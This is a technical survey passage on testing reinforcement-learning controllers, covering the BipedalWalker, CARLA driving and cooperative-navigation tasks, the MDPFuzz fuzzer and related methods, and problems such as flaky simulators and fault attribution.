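"Root cause" is also too strong a term for what a heatmap can show. It shows which inputs the controller was responding to, but the robot might have fallen even if the controller had responded to others. Rerunning the episode and letting the reference controller take over at different moments before the fall would be a more direct test. If the reference controller could prevent the fall by taking over 20 steps before it but not 10, the decisive mistake would probably lie between those two points. The usual rule against interfering during an episode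 doesn't have to apply here, because the tester has already found the failure.

Neither description mentions the obstacles that came before the fall. Pang and colleagues published recordings of three falls and one successful walk on MDPFuzz's *evaluation results* page, but they do not sort the falls by type or obstacle. The link between the terrain and the loss of balance is therefore still undescribed, although it is what this task is best suited to reveal.

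### Finding the obstacles responsible

If the robot completes the first example course but falls on the mutated one, and everything else is equal, the second pit caused the fall. The controller may get across a single pit but come out of it leaning too far forward, with too little flat ground to straighten up before the next one. Testing each obstacle separately would miss this fault.

A tester can also simplify a long failing course by replacing one obstacle at a time with flat ground and running the course again. If the robot still falls in the same way, that obstacle was not needed to cause the fall. Fifteen such runs would take about a second and a half at the speed of Kang and colleagues' random tests. The remaining obstacles together make the robot fall, and this short list is far more useful to an engineer than a list of 15 ground types that are mostly irrelevant. It would also show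 which of the thousands of failing courses share the same fault.

This only works with a fixed random seed, and Mazouni and Gotlieb point out that the original walker tests did not have one. They fixed the seed in their replication, as did Mazouni and colleagues in their study of fault diversity. But each course is then tested with only one random draw of the details the simulator leaves to chance, such as the height of a stump. A robot that clears a stump in that draw might trip over a slightly taller one. Running each failing course under several seeds would distinguish falls that depend on the order of the obstacles from those that depend on a particular obstacle size.

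### Faults outside the encoding

*Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) describes a search in simulation for terrain that is difficult for Cassie, a two-legged robot. On one terrain, the robot came off a high platform, landed badly and hit the ground with its pelvis. The search also found an unexpected behaviour that occurred only when a platform had a specific width. A tester using the BipedalWalker encoding can ask for a stump but can't specify its height, so they would find a fault like that only by chance. The Cassie search also ran every terrain 20 times, whereas a fixed-seed walker test runs each course once.

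BipedalWalker uses Box2D, a two-dimensional physics engine, so its robot can fall forward or backward but cannot fall sideways or turn. It therefore cannot make some of Cassie's errors, such as straying from its intended heading, which Cassie did on one terrain. Staying upright is much easier in two dimensions, which is one reason some later work uses the three-dimensional Humanoid task.

The tests also use only one robot, with the same legs and motors throughout, and all 24 of its sensor readings are correct at every step. A real robot's rangefinder may misplace the edge of a pit, or its foot sensor may report contact too late. The walker chooses each action from its current readings alone, so a single wrong value can directly affect its next action. Testers could add such errors to the simulator fairly easily, but they would then need a new argument for solvability, because even a perfect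 controller may be unable to avoid a pit that its sensors do not show.

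## Driving in the CARLA simulator, from 2017

A car in CARLA shares the road with traffic, so its crashes are harder to reproduce than the falls of the walker, which moves alone on fixed ground. It is also harder to tell who caused a crash.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced CARLA in 2017. It runs on Unreal Engine 4, a game engine that calculates the physics and renders the car's camera images. The user chooses a town, the weather and a route, and a module called TrafficManager controls all other road users. Researchers compare controllers on the public CARLA leaderboard, whose driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic offences.

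Simulating this much detail takes a lot of computing. According to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), CARLA tends to run slower than real time, which helps explain why driving tests take much longer than walking ones.

### What the controllers observe

Both controllers that Pang and colleagues tested in CARLA drive using camera images. Toromanoff and colleagues (2020) trained the first for 57 days by reinforcement learning, and it won the camera-only track of the CARLA competition. Chen and colleagues (2020) trained the second by imitation, in two stages. First, a network with access to the simulator's exact record of the scene learned to copy an expert driver. The camera-based controller then learned to copy that network.

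Kang and colleagues could not obtain the controllers from earlier studies, so they tested Roach, a reinforcement learner with 1.5 million weights. Roach observes a bird's-eye map of the surrounding roads, vehicles and traffic lights, which the simulator generates from its own data, instead of camera images. It also receives measurements such as the car's speed. Its developers built it to teach camera-based controllers, much like the first network of Chen and colleagues.

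| | Camera-based reinforcement learner | Imitation learner | Roach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested by | Pang and colleagues | Pang and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
| Observes | Camera images | Camera images | Bird's-eye map, own speed |
| Test case | Positions and angles of 100 vehicles | Positions and angles of 100 vehicles | 66 numbers |
| Length of a test | 100 frames | 200 frames | Up to 200 steps |
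| Failure | Collision | Collision | Collision or late arrival |

A camera-based controller that hits a parked van may have failed to recognise the van, or may have recognised it and steered badly. Roach always has the van on its map, so its crashes mostly come from poor driving decisions. Real cars have no such perfect map, and tests of Roach can't measure how often a car would crash because it misread a camera image.

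### From 406 numbers to 66

A test case in the 2022 study sets the starting position and angle of 100 vehicles, including the controlled car. A mutation adds a small random number to these values, typically about one unit for a position. CARLA rejects the new start if it is abnormal. Mazouni and Gotlieb report that this encoding contains 406 numbers. Four numbers per vehicle (three for position and one for angle) would account for 400 of them.

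Most of these numbers have little effect on any one test. A car that starts from rest covers well under 150 metres in ten seconds of city driving, so it doesn't encounter most of the traffic in town. The list may also not match the vehicles on the road. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* points out that CARLA does not record how many vehicles it placed, so a tester who asks for 100 has to count them separately.

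Kang and colleagues use 66 numbers to describe the start and end of the route, the weather, the initial state of the car and the positions of the other vehicles. Mutations change 63 of them. The paper does not list the three that stay fixed, but they may be the start, the end and the weather, since the other 63 could be three numbers for each of 21 vehicles. Fixing the weather would make sense for Roach, since rain and low sun mainly affect what a camera picks up.

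Kang and colleagues changed the controller, the encoding and the definition of failure, although they write that they follow the settings of earlier studies. Their car must reach its destination within 200 steps, which is 10 seconds at CARLA's default of 20 updates per second, or 20 seconds at the rate Pang and colleagues used. A careful car stuck behind slow traffic could easily miss this limit.

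This makes failure rates hard to compare. Roach failed on 7.2% of 1,000 random starts, whereas the camera-based reinforcement learner crashed only once in two hours of random sampling. Roach may be the worse driver, or its tests may have been longer and the failure rule stricter. Kang and colleagues combine both kinds of failure in one count, so it is unclear how many of Roach's "crashes" were collisions.

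### Brief and lasting mistakes

The experiment in which Pang and colleagues forced the steering hard left or hard right suggested that this controller recovers easily from odd decisions. In one illustration, they changed its steering two seconds into a run from almost straight (0.02) to a clear right turn (0.5), and the car was soon driving nearly straight again. Dividing the collision rates by the number of forced frames gives a less reassuring picture:

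| Frames forced, out of 100 | Runs with a collision | Collision rate per forced frame |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 0.30% |
| 10 | 2.3% | 0.23% |
| 25 | 6.0% | 0.24% |
| 50 | 11.5% | 0.23% |

From five forced frames upwards, each extra frame raises the collision rate by roughly a quarter of a percentage point. At that rate, 1,000 runs with a single forced frame should produce two or three collisions, with about a 10% chance of none. Every wrong decision could therefore still carry a small risk, despite the zero in the first row. That zero only makes a risk above about 0.3% unlikely.

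The forced errors also partly cancel out. If left and right are equally likely, 50 forced frames typically leave an excess of only about seven in one direction (the square root of 50), or 0.7 seconds of steering. A controller that misreads a scene may instead make the same mistake in every frame, so its errors would add up.

In one crash that Pang and colleagues found with the same controller, the car starts at rest, touching nothing. Over the next five seconds it accelerates without adjusting its steering and runs into a fence. Turning left, reversing or staying put would have avoided the crash, but the controller did none of these in about 50 consecutive decisions.

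Pang and colleagues don't explain this failure. The starting angle is a plausible cause, because mutations also turn the controlled car and may have pointed it at the fence at an angle that was rare in training. A tester could check this by repeating the run with the car turned back towards its lane a few degrees at a time. If the crash disappears, the controller handles unusual headings badly. If it remains, the fault is more serious, because the car could hit the fence from a position that occurs in everyday driving.

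### Different results from the same test

Repeating a CARLA run may give a different result. Some of the randomness is deliberate, such as which way other vehicles turn at intersections, which Mazouni and Gotlieb could not control. If a van turns left in one run and goes straight in the next, one run may end in a crash and the other in a pass.

The rest of the variation is unintended. Game engines run many calculations at once for speed, and the order in which these finish can vary. This can shift a car's position by a few centimetres, which hardly matters in a game but can decide whether two cars collide in a safety test.

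*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) measured how much the positions of vehicles and pedestrians varied when encounters between them were repeated in CARLA. The variation was acceptable only if the computer was at 75% load or less and the run ended at the first collision. Running many simulations at once to save time may therefore make results less repeatable.

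A test is "flaky" if it can pass on one run and fail on another when nobody has changed the test or the controller. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, found that flaky tests were common across two simulators and five test set-ups, and affected the results of randomised testing tools.

Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, cut the leaderboard's long routes into 128 scenarios of about five minutes and ran each one ten times. The controller was TransFuser++, which uses a camera and a laser scanner. In 31.3% of the scenarios, the number of offences changed from run to run. In one, the car meets a red car at a four-way stop, and four runs ended in four different ways:

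- The two cars blocked each other and neither could move.
- The car crossed the junction safely.
- The car tried to cross and hit the red car.
- The cars blocked each other at first, and then the controlled car pushed on and hit both the red car and a motorcyclist.

Osikowicz and colleagues attribute the differences to the simulator because the controller's weights were fixed and its randomness was controlled. In other systems, the controller's timing can also contribute. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes a wheeled robot whose outcomes may vary because the time its network takes to compute an action varies. Timing matters less in the CARLA tests, where the simulator and the controller take turns.

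In a follow-up, *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 short routes with one dangerous event each. They used a newer version of CARLA, the same one that Kang and colleagues used, and found that 43.6% of the scenarios were flaky. Collisions with other vehicles were among the results that changed most often. Runs already differed considerably within the first ten seconds, the length of a whole test of the camera-based reinforcement learner.

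In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky, and the earlier study had found none. The MetaDrive tests also used a different controller and had no pedestrians, so the choice of simulator may not explain all of the difference from CARLA.

The percentages also depend on how the researchers counted. The 2025 study counts a scenario as flaky if the car goes through one red light in some runs and two in others, even though it fails every time. This makes the share of flaky scenarios larger than it would be if only changes between pass and fail counted. On the other hand, ten runs miss many rare crashes. If a car crashes in 5% of runs, ten runs have only a 40% chance of including a crash.

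This randomness can mislead a fuzzer, because a mutated start can earn less reward than the original by chance. It also makes repairs harder to check. If a start leads to a crash in one run out of ten, a single pass after retraining is almost no evidence that the repair worked, because the old controller would have passed 90% of the time.

Repeating tests helps but is slow. The random tests of Kang and colleagues took about 18 seconds each, so in the time they spent on 2,377 starts, they could have run only about 240 starts ten times each. Repeating only the crashes takes less time. At a failure rate of 7.2%, about 170 starts would crash, and running each of them ten more times would take just under nine hours. The tester could then report how often each of these starts leads to a crash.

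*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes another approach, which is to run tests in two simulators and trust the results more when the simulators agree. This is difficult with controllers made for CARLA. Osikowicz and colleagues used a different controller in MetaDrive because TransFuser++ would have needed substantial changes to run there.

### A test generator that lost its advantage

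The way a program registers collisions can affect a comparison more than random variation does. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (Haq, Shin and Briand, 2022) introduced MORLOT, a test generator that uses reinforcement learning to find ways to make a car fail. Unlike MDPFuzz, it changes the traffic during the episode. At each step it picks one of 17 small actions, such as slightly increasing the throttle of the vehicle in front, moving a pedestrian or thickening the fog.

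MORLOT tested TransFuser, a predecessor of TransFuser++, on a straight road, a left turn and a right turn. It searched for violations of six requirements: keep to the lane, avoid the vehicle in front, avoid the pedestrian, avoid fixed objects, arrive on time and obey traffic rules. In the original study, MORLOT found violations of more of these requirements than random testing did.

Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, reran the published code and found a setting that its documentation had not originally mentioned. Random testing used CARLA's collision sensors only when this setting was off. By default it was on, and the program registered a collision only if the distance it calculated between objects was zero or less. In most real collisions, this distance came close to zero but did not reach it. MORLOT was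 unaffected because its code set the distance to zero whenever a sensor detected contact.

Giamattei and colleagues ran each method 20 times per route, for four hours each time. These are the average numbers of violations per run:

| Route | MORLOT | Random testing with sensors | Random testing with distances only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
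| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

Random testing with distances only registered no collisions with the vehicle in front in 240 hours, but with sensors it registered more than nine per run on the left turn alone. The results for MORLOT and for random testing with distances only matched those of the original paper, so the original comparison probably used the unfavourable setting. When both methods used sensors, the number of requirements they broke did not differ statistically significantly.

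MORLOT had learned very little. It used Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every state. Each state consisted of 19 measurements, such as positions and speeds, at full precision, so the same state almost never occurred twice. As a result, the table grew with nearly every step, and MORLOT could hardly ever use the values it had stored.

MORLOT's choice of goals caused a second problem. It kept a separate table for each requirement and followed the table for whichever unbroken requirement had the highest recent reward. The reward for approaching an object was 1 divided by the distance to it. Fixed objects such as signs and traffic lights are often near the road, so this reward stayed high even when there was no prospect of a collision. After breaking the easier requirements, MORLOT spent the rest of its time trying to make the car hit a fixed object,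 which did not happen in any run.

Giamattei and colleagues then replaced the table with a neural network, which can treat similar states alike, and gave it the single goal of causing a collision with the vehicle in front. On the straight road and the right turn, the new generator caused about twice as many of these collisions as random testing. A version that kept the table but had the same single goal did no better than random testing, so the improvement came from the network.

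On the left turn, the new generator did worse than random testing. It received a small reward at every step for reducing the distance to the tested car and a very large one for a collision. Because collisions were rare, it mainly learned to steer the front vehicle back towards the tested car, which seldom led to a collision on this route. Random testing did better because its small steering changes mostly cancelled out, so the front vehicle drove straight on into an obstacle at the start of the bend, and TransFuser then hit it.

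The redesign shows that a learning test generator can beat random testing in CARLA, but only for one requirement and one controller, on two of three routes. The collisions were also very similar. In nearly all of them, TransFuser failed to avoid the front vehicle, which had stopped partly in TransFuser's lane, usually after hitting an obstacle.

### Who is at fault

Steering into an obstacle on purpose is strange, but a stationary car that partly blocks a lane is an ordinary hazard, and a driver should be able to stop for it. At 30 km/h, a car that begins to brake after half a second and slows by 6 m/s every second needs about 10 metres to stop. If TransFuser hits a vehicle that came to rest 20 metres ahead, it is clearly at fault. If the vehicle ahead hits an obstacle and stops dead only five metres in front of TransFuser, TransFuser can't brake in time, but it may have been following too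 closely. If the other vehicle reverses into it, TransFuser may have done nothing wrong. A simple count of collisions treats all three cases alike.

Giamattei and colleagues cite accident reports in which other vehicles' manoeuvres caused more than 80% of the crashes involving self-driving cars in California. They use this as a reason to test with difficult traffic, but it also means that many collisions found this way may not be the tested controller's fault.

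Pang and colleagues argue that staying put is always safe, but they don't report testing this. A tester could easily do so by rerunning each crash scenario with the controlled car's brakes on throughout, repeating it several times because the traffic is random. If another vehicle still hits the car, the crash should not count against the controller.

Other researchers look for proof that a different driver would have avoided the crash. Giamattei and colleagues describe a method by Calò and colleagues (2020) that first searches for a collision and then for different settings of the same driving system that prevent it. The reference controller of Kang and colleagues serves a similar purpose. In CARLA, though, two controllers given the same start may not meet the same traffic. The reference controller may pass only because a van turned the other way, so one run of each controller is weak evidence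 that the crash was avoidable.

A crash may not be the tested controller's fault even if another controller would reliably avoid it. Suppose a car stops at a red light and the vehicle behind runs into it. A reference controller that ran the light would have avoided the collision and reached its destination. Kang and colleagues check only for collisions and late arrival, so they would count this crash as a fault of the car that stopped.

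## Cooperative navigation by three agents, from 2017

The team under test causes every collision in cooperative navigation because nothing else moves, whereas in CARLA the traffic around the tested car may be to blame. It is often unclear, though, which agent made the mistake.

In *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) used this task, also called Simple Spread, to compare training methods. Three agents move around a flat arena and have to cover three landmarks without bumping into each other. Each agent observes where the landmarks and the other agents are relative to itself.

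The agents share a reward, which at each step has roughly this form:

r = −(d₁ + d₂ + d₃) − c · (number of collisions)

Here d₁ is the distance from the first landmark to the nearest agent, d₂ and d₃ are the corresponding distances for the other two landmarks, and c is the penalty for a collision. No landmark is assigned to a particular agent, so the agents have to work out which of them goes to each one.

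### Training with a critic that sees everyone

Like the walker, each agent has an actor and, during training, a critic. The simplest approach is to train each agent separately, with a critic that receives only that agent's observations and actions. But the other agents are learning too. A move towards the left landmark may work well until a second agent starts moving there too. The same move then leads to collisions, and the first agent's critic lacks the information to account for the change.

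Lowe and colleagues use a toy example to show how quickly this gets worse with more agents. Each of N agents picks one of two actions at random, and the team earns a reward only if all pick the first. A trial is informative only when that happens, so the chance that it moves training in the right direction is (1/2)ᴺ, or one in eight for three agents.

Their method, MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), gives every agent a critic that sees the observations x and the actions of the whole team. Agent i's critic learns from the target

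yᵢ = rᵢ + γ · Qᵢ(x′, a₁′, a₂′, a₃′)

where rᵢ is the agent's reward, γ is 0.95, x′ is what the team observes one step later, and a₁′, a₂′ and a₃′ are the actions the three actors would choose then. Because the critic knows what everyone did, changes in the other agents' behaviour no longer look like unexplained changes in the environment.

The critics are used only during training. Afterward, each actor chooses its actions from its own observation, without messages or memory. Lowe and colleagues mention other agents' velocities when describing a predator-prey task but mention only positions for this one, so an agent can probably see where another agent is but not which way it is moving.

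They compared MADDPG with DDPG, the same kind of training with separate critics:

| | MADDPG | DDPG |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions per episode, three agents | 0.209 | 0.375 |
| Collisions per episode, six agents | 1.366 | 1.585 |
| Distance, three agents | 1.767 | 1.858 |
| Distance, six agents | 3.345 | 3.350 |

With three agents, MADDPG reduced collisions by 44%. With six, the reduction was only 14%, and the distances were almost identical.

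Lowe and colleagues call the distance an average, but it is probably a sum over the landmarks. The arena is about two units wide, and two random points in a square of that size are 1.04 apart on average, which is less than the reported distance. The reported distance also nearly doubles with six landmarks. If it is a sum, each of the three landmarks was about 0.59 from the nearest agent on average. The agents were then far from covering the landmarks, although the figure may include distances measured while they were still on the way.

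### A collision as a cost or as a crash

During training, collisions and distance from the landmarks both reduce the team's reward, so the team can accept a collision to stay closer to the landmarks. Suppose the penalty is 1 point for each step of contact, and two agents have to pass each other. Brushing past, with one step of contact, loses 1 point. Going around loses 1.5 points if it leaves a landmark 0.1 further from its nearest agent for 15 steps. A team that had learned to maximize this reward perfectly would brush past.

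Pang and colleagues would record that as a crash, because their oracle counts any collision between two agents as a failure. They also call every crash from a solvable starting state a bug in the controller. But whether this crash is a bug depends on what the controller was supposed to do.

If the controller's job was to maximize the reward, a collision is a fault only when the team could have received more reward without it. Retraining on the same reward would not and should not remove the brush in the example. If the agents stand for real robots that must never touch, any collision is a fault, and the mistake lies in the reward, which penalized contact too little.

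The second reading needs an assumption from outside the task, because contact does no damage in this simulated world. In keep-away, another task in the same paper, agents push each other off landmarks on purpose. Counting every contact is still a reasonable way to compare testing tools, since the rule is clear and the same for all of them, but the count is weaker evidence that the agents learned badly. Retraining with a much higher penalty would help to distinguish poor learning from a penalty that was too low. If the collisions disappear and the landmarks stay covered, the original penalty was too low; if the collisions continue, the agents probably can't coordinate well enough to avoid them.

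The published collision rates also differ widely. Pang and colleagues used OpenAI's code to train their agents to the performance Lowe and colleagues reported, about one collision in every five episodes. Yet MDPFuzz, which searches for crashes, found only about 81 in 531,000 tests, or one in 6,600.

Part of the gap may come from the starting positions. If the agents are discs with a radius of 0.15 and start at random places in the arena, two of them already overlap in about one start in six. The testers exclude such starts. Lowe and colleagues may also have counted one long contact as several collisions. Mazouni and Gotlieb later found faults in the test code for this task, one of which probably made many of the tests very short. The size of each effect is unknown, so 0.209 collisions per episode can't be used as a failure rate for the tests.

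### Two agents and one landmark

Pang and colleagues mutate the starting positions of the three agents. All agents start at rest, a validity check rejects starts in which agents touch, and each test lasts 100 steps. As in the driving task, a team that never moves passes every test, so every valid start is solvable.

Mazouni and Gotlieb say there are 12 input values but do not list them. Six must be the agents' coordinates. The other six could be their speeds, which are always zero, or the landmarks' coordinates.

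Coverage figures from He and colleagues' study of curiosity-driven testing suggest that the landmarks probably differ from one seed to the next, while mutations move only the agents. He and colleagues divided the range of each of the 12 values into five bins, which gives 5¹², or about 244 million, combinations. MDPFuzz covered 0.034% of them, or about 83,000. If only the agents' six coordinates had varied, it could have covered at most 5⁶, or 15,625.

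Here is one possible test, with positions given as (x, y) and the same disc size and penalty as before:

| | Position |
|---|---|
| Agent A | (−0.6, 0) |
| Agent B | (0.6, 0) |
| Agent C | (0, −0.8) |
| Landmarks | (0, 0), (0, 0.8) and (0, −0.8) |

Agent C is already on the lower landmark. A and B are both 0.6 from the central landmark and 1.0 from the upper one. If both head for the central landmark at the same speed, they touch after each has travelled 0.45. If either goes to the upper landmark instead, the three agents can cover all three landmarks without touching.

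Neither agent can tell from a single observation that the other is also heading for the centre. But because they have separate networks, they can learn a convention, such as B always taking the upper landmark when the distances are equal. A crash would show that they had not learned a convention that covers this start.

The reward only partly helps a fuzzer find such a case. It starts at −1.6 and rises to about −0.96 as A and B approach the centre, then drops by 1 when they touch. If B had gone to the upper landmark, the reward would have been about −0.70 by the same moment. A low reward can therefore indicate that two agents chose the same landmark, but it can't show how narrowly they missed each other, because the penalty applies only on contact. They incur no collision penalty whether they stop 0.02 or 0.2 apart.

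### Where the crashes start

He and colleagues plotted the agents' positions in the crash-triggering scenarios that three tools found, and two of the tools differed clearly. G-Model, which trains a generative model to produce new scenarios, mostly found crashes with agents near the edge of the arena. CureFuzz, a fuzzer that favours states a small neural network can't yet predict, found crashes that were more spread out. G-Model found more crashes in total but had lower coverage, and He and colleagues attribute both results to its focus on the edge.

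The plot is good evidence that the two tools search different places, which supports the suggestion to combine them. It is much weaker evidence of where the team is most likely to fail. If G-Model mostly generates starts near the edge, most of its crashes will be there even if the team fails equally often everywhere. Even with random starts, almost half have at least one agent within 0.1 of the edge. To find where the team is weak, one would also need to plot the tests that passed, or compare failure rates for random starts near the edge and in the middle.

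Mazouni and Gotlieb also compared where crashes occurred by reducing the 12 values to two dimensions and plotting them. Crashes from random testing were widespread, while those from the fuzzers formed clusters that random testing covered less. They caution that such a plot simplifies high-dimensional data.

Neither plot can show a coordination failure, because that depends on where the agents are relative to each other and to the landmarks. In the example above, A and B conflict because they are equally far from the central landmark. The same conflict could arise anywhere in the arena, so a plot of separate positions would not show it. Plotting the difference between two agents' distances to their nearest common landmark would be more informative. If crashes cluster around zero, the agents have trouble deciding which of them should go to the landmark.

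Lin and colleagues expect failures to be more likely when the agents start close together. This is an intuition based on the task description, not a measured result. Close agents have less room to correct a mistake, so the expectation seems reasonable, but A and B can collide even when they start 1.2 apart.

### Testing methods made for teams

The fuzzers treat the three agents as a single controller. *Enhancing multi-agent system testing with diversity-guided exploration and adaptive critical state exploitation* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents MASTest, which searches for scenarios in which either individual agents or the whole team behave in new ways. It divides the state space into a grid to compare behaviours. It also changes agents' actions at critical states to trigger more failures.

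On cooperative navigation, the failure scenarios the method found were on average 30% to 104% farther apart than the baselines', and it found 71% to 300% more failure patterns. The pattern counts may be small. For example, 12 patterns against 7 and 3 for the baselines would give almost exactly the same range.

MASTest changes an agent's action partway through an episode, which tests usually avoid. If it turns agent A towards agent B at a critical moment and they collide, the trained team might never have made that mistake on its own. The test therefore measures whether the other agents can cope with a teammate's error. This matters for real robots, which slip and misread their sensors, but MASTest's failures should not be added to those from fair starts.

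According to Kang and colleagues, ARTS turns a set share of the agents into antagonists. With three agents, at least one must be an antagonist, which leaves two to cover three landmarks while the third works against them. If the antagonist is as fast as its teammates, they may be unable to avoid it, so a collision is weak evidence of a fault in the other two. Kang and colleagues also note that adversarial methods of this kind usually take a lot of time because they rely on access to the networks' internals.

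Wang and Xie (2026), in *FairTest*, look for a different failure, in which some agents earn much less than others. They measure it with Jain's fairness index, where xᵢ is agent i's total reward in the episode:

J = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)² / (3 · (x₁² + x₂² + x₃²))

The index is 1 when the agents' rewards are equal and 0.67 when they are −10, −10 and −40. An episode fails if the index is at or below a chosen threshold. In the family of simulated tasks that includes cooperative navigation, FairTest found 43% or 106% more of these failures than the best of four other methods, one of which was MASTest, depending on how the agents had been trained.

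The index requires a separate reward for each agent. If all three receive the same team reward, the index is always 1, even when one agent does nothing.

### Which agent made the mistake

Separate rewards would not show which agent caused a collision either, because the agent that was hit may lose as much reward as the one that ran into it. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) describes a similar difficulty in training, the credit assignment problem, in which each agent has to work out its own contribution from the team's reward.

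A tester can at least rerun the episode, change one agent's action at one step, and see whether the collision still happens. Trying all four alternative actions for each of the three agents at each of 100 steps takes 1,200 runs, or a few minutes at the speed of the MDPFuzz tests. Replacing an agent with one from another team would be less reliable, because the replacement may have learned a different convention about who gives way and could cause new collisions.

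Reruns show which agents could have prevented the collision, but those agents are not always at fault. In the example, either A or B could have prevented it by choosing differently. If A instead ran into C while C was resting on its landmark, C could perhaps have dodged, but most people would blame A. The shared reward contains no right-of-way rule, so to blame A the tester has to supply one, for instance that an agent already on a landmark may stay there.

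## One fuzzer on all four tasks, 2022

Researchers built the four tasks for different purposes, and Pang and colleagues used all four to show that one fuzzer could find crashes in very different controllers. Some earlier methods of finding failures needed more information than the fuzzer did, such as a record of the controller's training.

### Learning from weaker controllers

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) searched for failures on two tasks. In the racing simulator TORCS, each test case was the shape of a track, and the controller failed if the car hit a wall. On the other task, each test case was the starting pose of a simulated humanoid, and the controller failed if the humanoid fell.

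After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, the typical humanoid controller fell only once in 110,000 episodes. Collecting enough of its falls to learn a pattern would have taken longer than the training. The controller fell often early in training, so Uesato and colleagues used these early failures to train a second network, which estimates the probability f(x) that a start x leads to a failure. This network also receives the stage of training as an input, so it can account for the controller's improvement.

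To find a failure, they drew many random starts, ran the controller only from the one with the highest estimate, and repeated this until it failed. These are the medians for five controllers per task:

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to first failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to first failure, with predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Time to first failure, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
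| Time to first failure, with predictor | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Time to train the predictor | 5 minutes | 70 minutes |

Even including the time to train the predictor, the search was 27 times faster than random testing on the driving task and 61 times faster on the humanoid.

The predictor can also help estimate the failure rate. Uesato and colleagues accept each random start with probability √f(x), so most of the episodes they run are dangerous. To correct for this, they weight each failure by 1/√f(x). For example, they accept half of the starts with f = 0.25, so a failure from one of these counts twice. A failure from a start with f = 0.0001 counts 100 times. The average weighted result, multiplied by the average of √f over all random starts, is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate.

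For the humanoid, 15,000 episodes were enough to estimate the true rate to within a factor of three with 95% probability, compared with 510,000 for random testing. Testers can't make this correction with a fuzzer because they don't know how likely it was to generate each test.

The method assumes that weak and strong controllers fail in related ways. *DreamTest* provides some evidence on this from three other tasks, by rerunning thousands of starts from the training records with the final controller. About 60% of the recorded failures in a parking task and a humanoid task, and nearly 40% in a driving task, no longer occurred. Early failures are therefore a poor list of the final controller's failures, but they still help predict them. A simple classifier trained on the same records scored two to four times as high as a random ranking at identifying the final controller's failures.

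That classifier comes from Indago, a tool that builds on an idea from Uesato and colleagues. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023) compared Indago with replaying starts from training. On the humanoid task, Indago found 12 failures on average and replaying found one. The researchers then trained each controller further on the failing starts until it passed them, which proves, without a second controller, that the starts were solvable.

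Pang and colleagues object that such methods depend heavily on training records, which limits their ability to find new kinds of crashes, and that they are specific to one model or scenario. The second objection is a little unfair to Uesato and colleagues, who used the same method for driving and balancing, but the need for training records is a real obstacle on the four tasks. The ACAS Xu networks were trained from a table, not on flown encounters, so no record of early crashes exists. A tester who downloads a finished controller may also lack its training records.

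### How MDPFuzz searches

MDPFuzz uses no training records. For each task, the tester supplies a way to draw random starts, a way to mutate a start and check that it is still valid, and a rule for recognising a crash. The simulator supplies the states and total reward of each episode. The rest of the procedure is the same for every task:

1. Draw random starts for two hours and store them as seeds. Measure how sensitive the controller is to small changes in each one.
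2. Pick a seed, with a probability proportional to its sensitivity.
3. Mutate the seed and check that the new start is valid.
4. Run the controller from the new start.
5. If it crashes, record the test case. If it doesn't, add the new start to the pool when it earned less reward than the seed or produced a new kind of state sequence.
6. Return to step 2 until 12 hours have passed.

If r is the total reward from a start s, and r′ is the total reward after a small random change Δs to that start, then

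sensitivity = |r − r′| / ‖Δs‖

where ‖Δs‖ is the size of the change. Suppose a driving seed earns a reward of 50, but only 20 after a change of size 2. Its sensitivity is 15. If the pool contains two other seeds, with sensitivities of 3 and 2, the fuzzer picks the first one 75% of the time. The reasoning is that if one small change can greatly alter the outcome, another may cause a crash.

This is a rough measure, because it uses only one random change per seed. A starting state in the driving task has about 400 numbers, and the change that would cause a crash may be in a different direction. The formula also treats a rise in reward the same as a fall. In CARLA, part of the difference between r and r′ may come from the simulator's randomness.

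The measure makes even less sense for the walker. Gym's code numbers flat ground 0, a stump 1, steps 2 and a pit 3, so replacing flat ground with a pit counts as three times as large a change as replacing it with a stump. If both replacements reduce the robot's reward by the same amount, the formula gives the pit a third of the stump's sensitivity, just because of how the programmers numbered the obstacles.

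The reward rule in step 5 compares each new start only with the seed it came from. The fuzzer can therefore approach a crash gradually, for example by keeping a start that earns 48, then a mutation of it that earns 45. It does not put crashing starts back into the pool, but it can pick the same near miss many times and record each slightly different crash that results, so there may be far more crashes than faults.

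### When a state sequence counts as new

A search guided only by reward could stay in one area where the controller performs badly, so MDPFuzz also keeps starting states that lead to unfamiliar behaviour, even if their reward is high. Pang and colleagues compare this coverage guidance to the way ordinary fuzzers keep inputs that reach new parts of a program's code.

MDPFuzz estimates how densely the sequences seen so far cover the region around a new one, and treats the new sequence as unfamiliar if the density is low. Comparing the new sequence with every stored one would get slower as the pool grows. In the CARLA task, such a comparison took 54 seconds with 1,000 stored sequences and 157 seconds with 3,000.

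Estimating this directly would be hard, because 100 driving states with 17 numbers each make a sequence of 1,700 numbers. The Markov assumption simplifies the problem. If each state depends only on the one before it, the density of a whole sequence is

p(s₀) × ∏ p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ)

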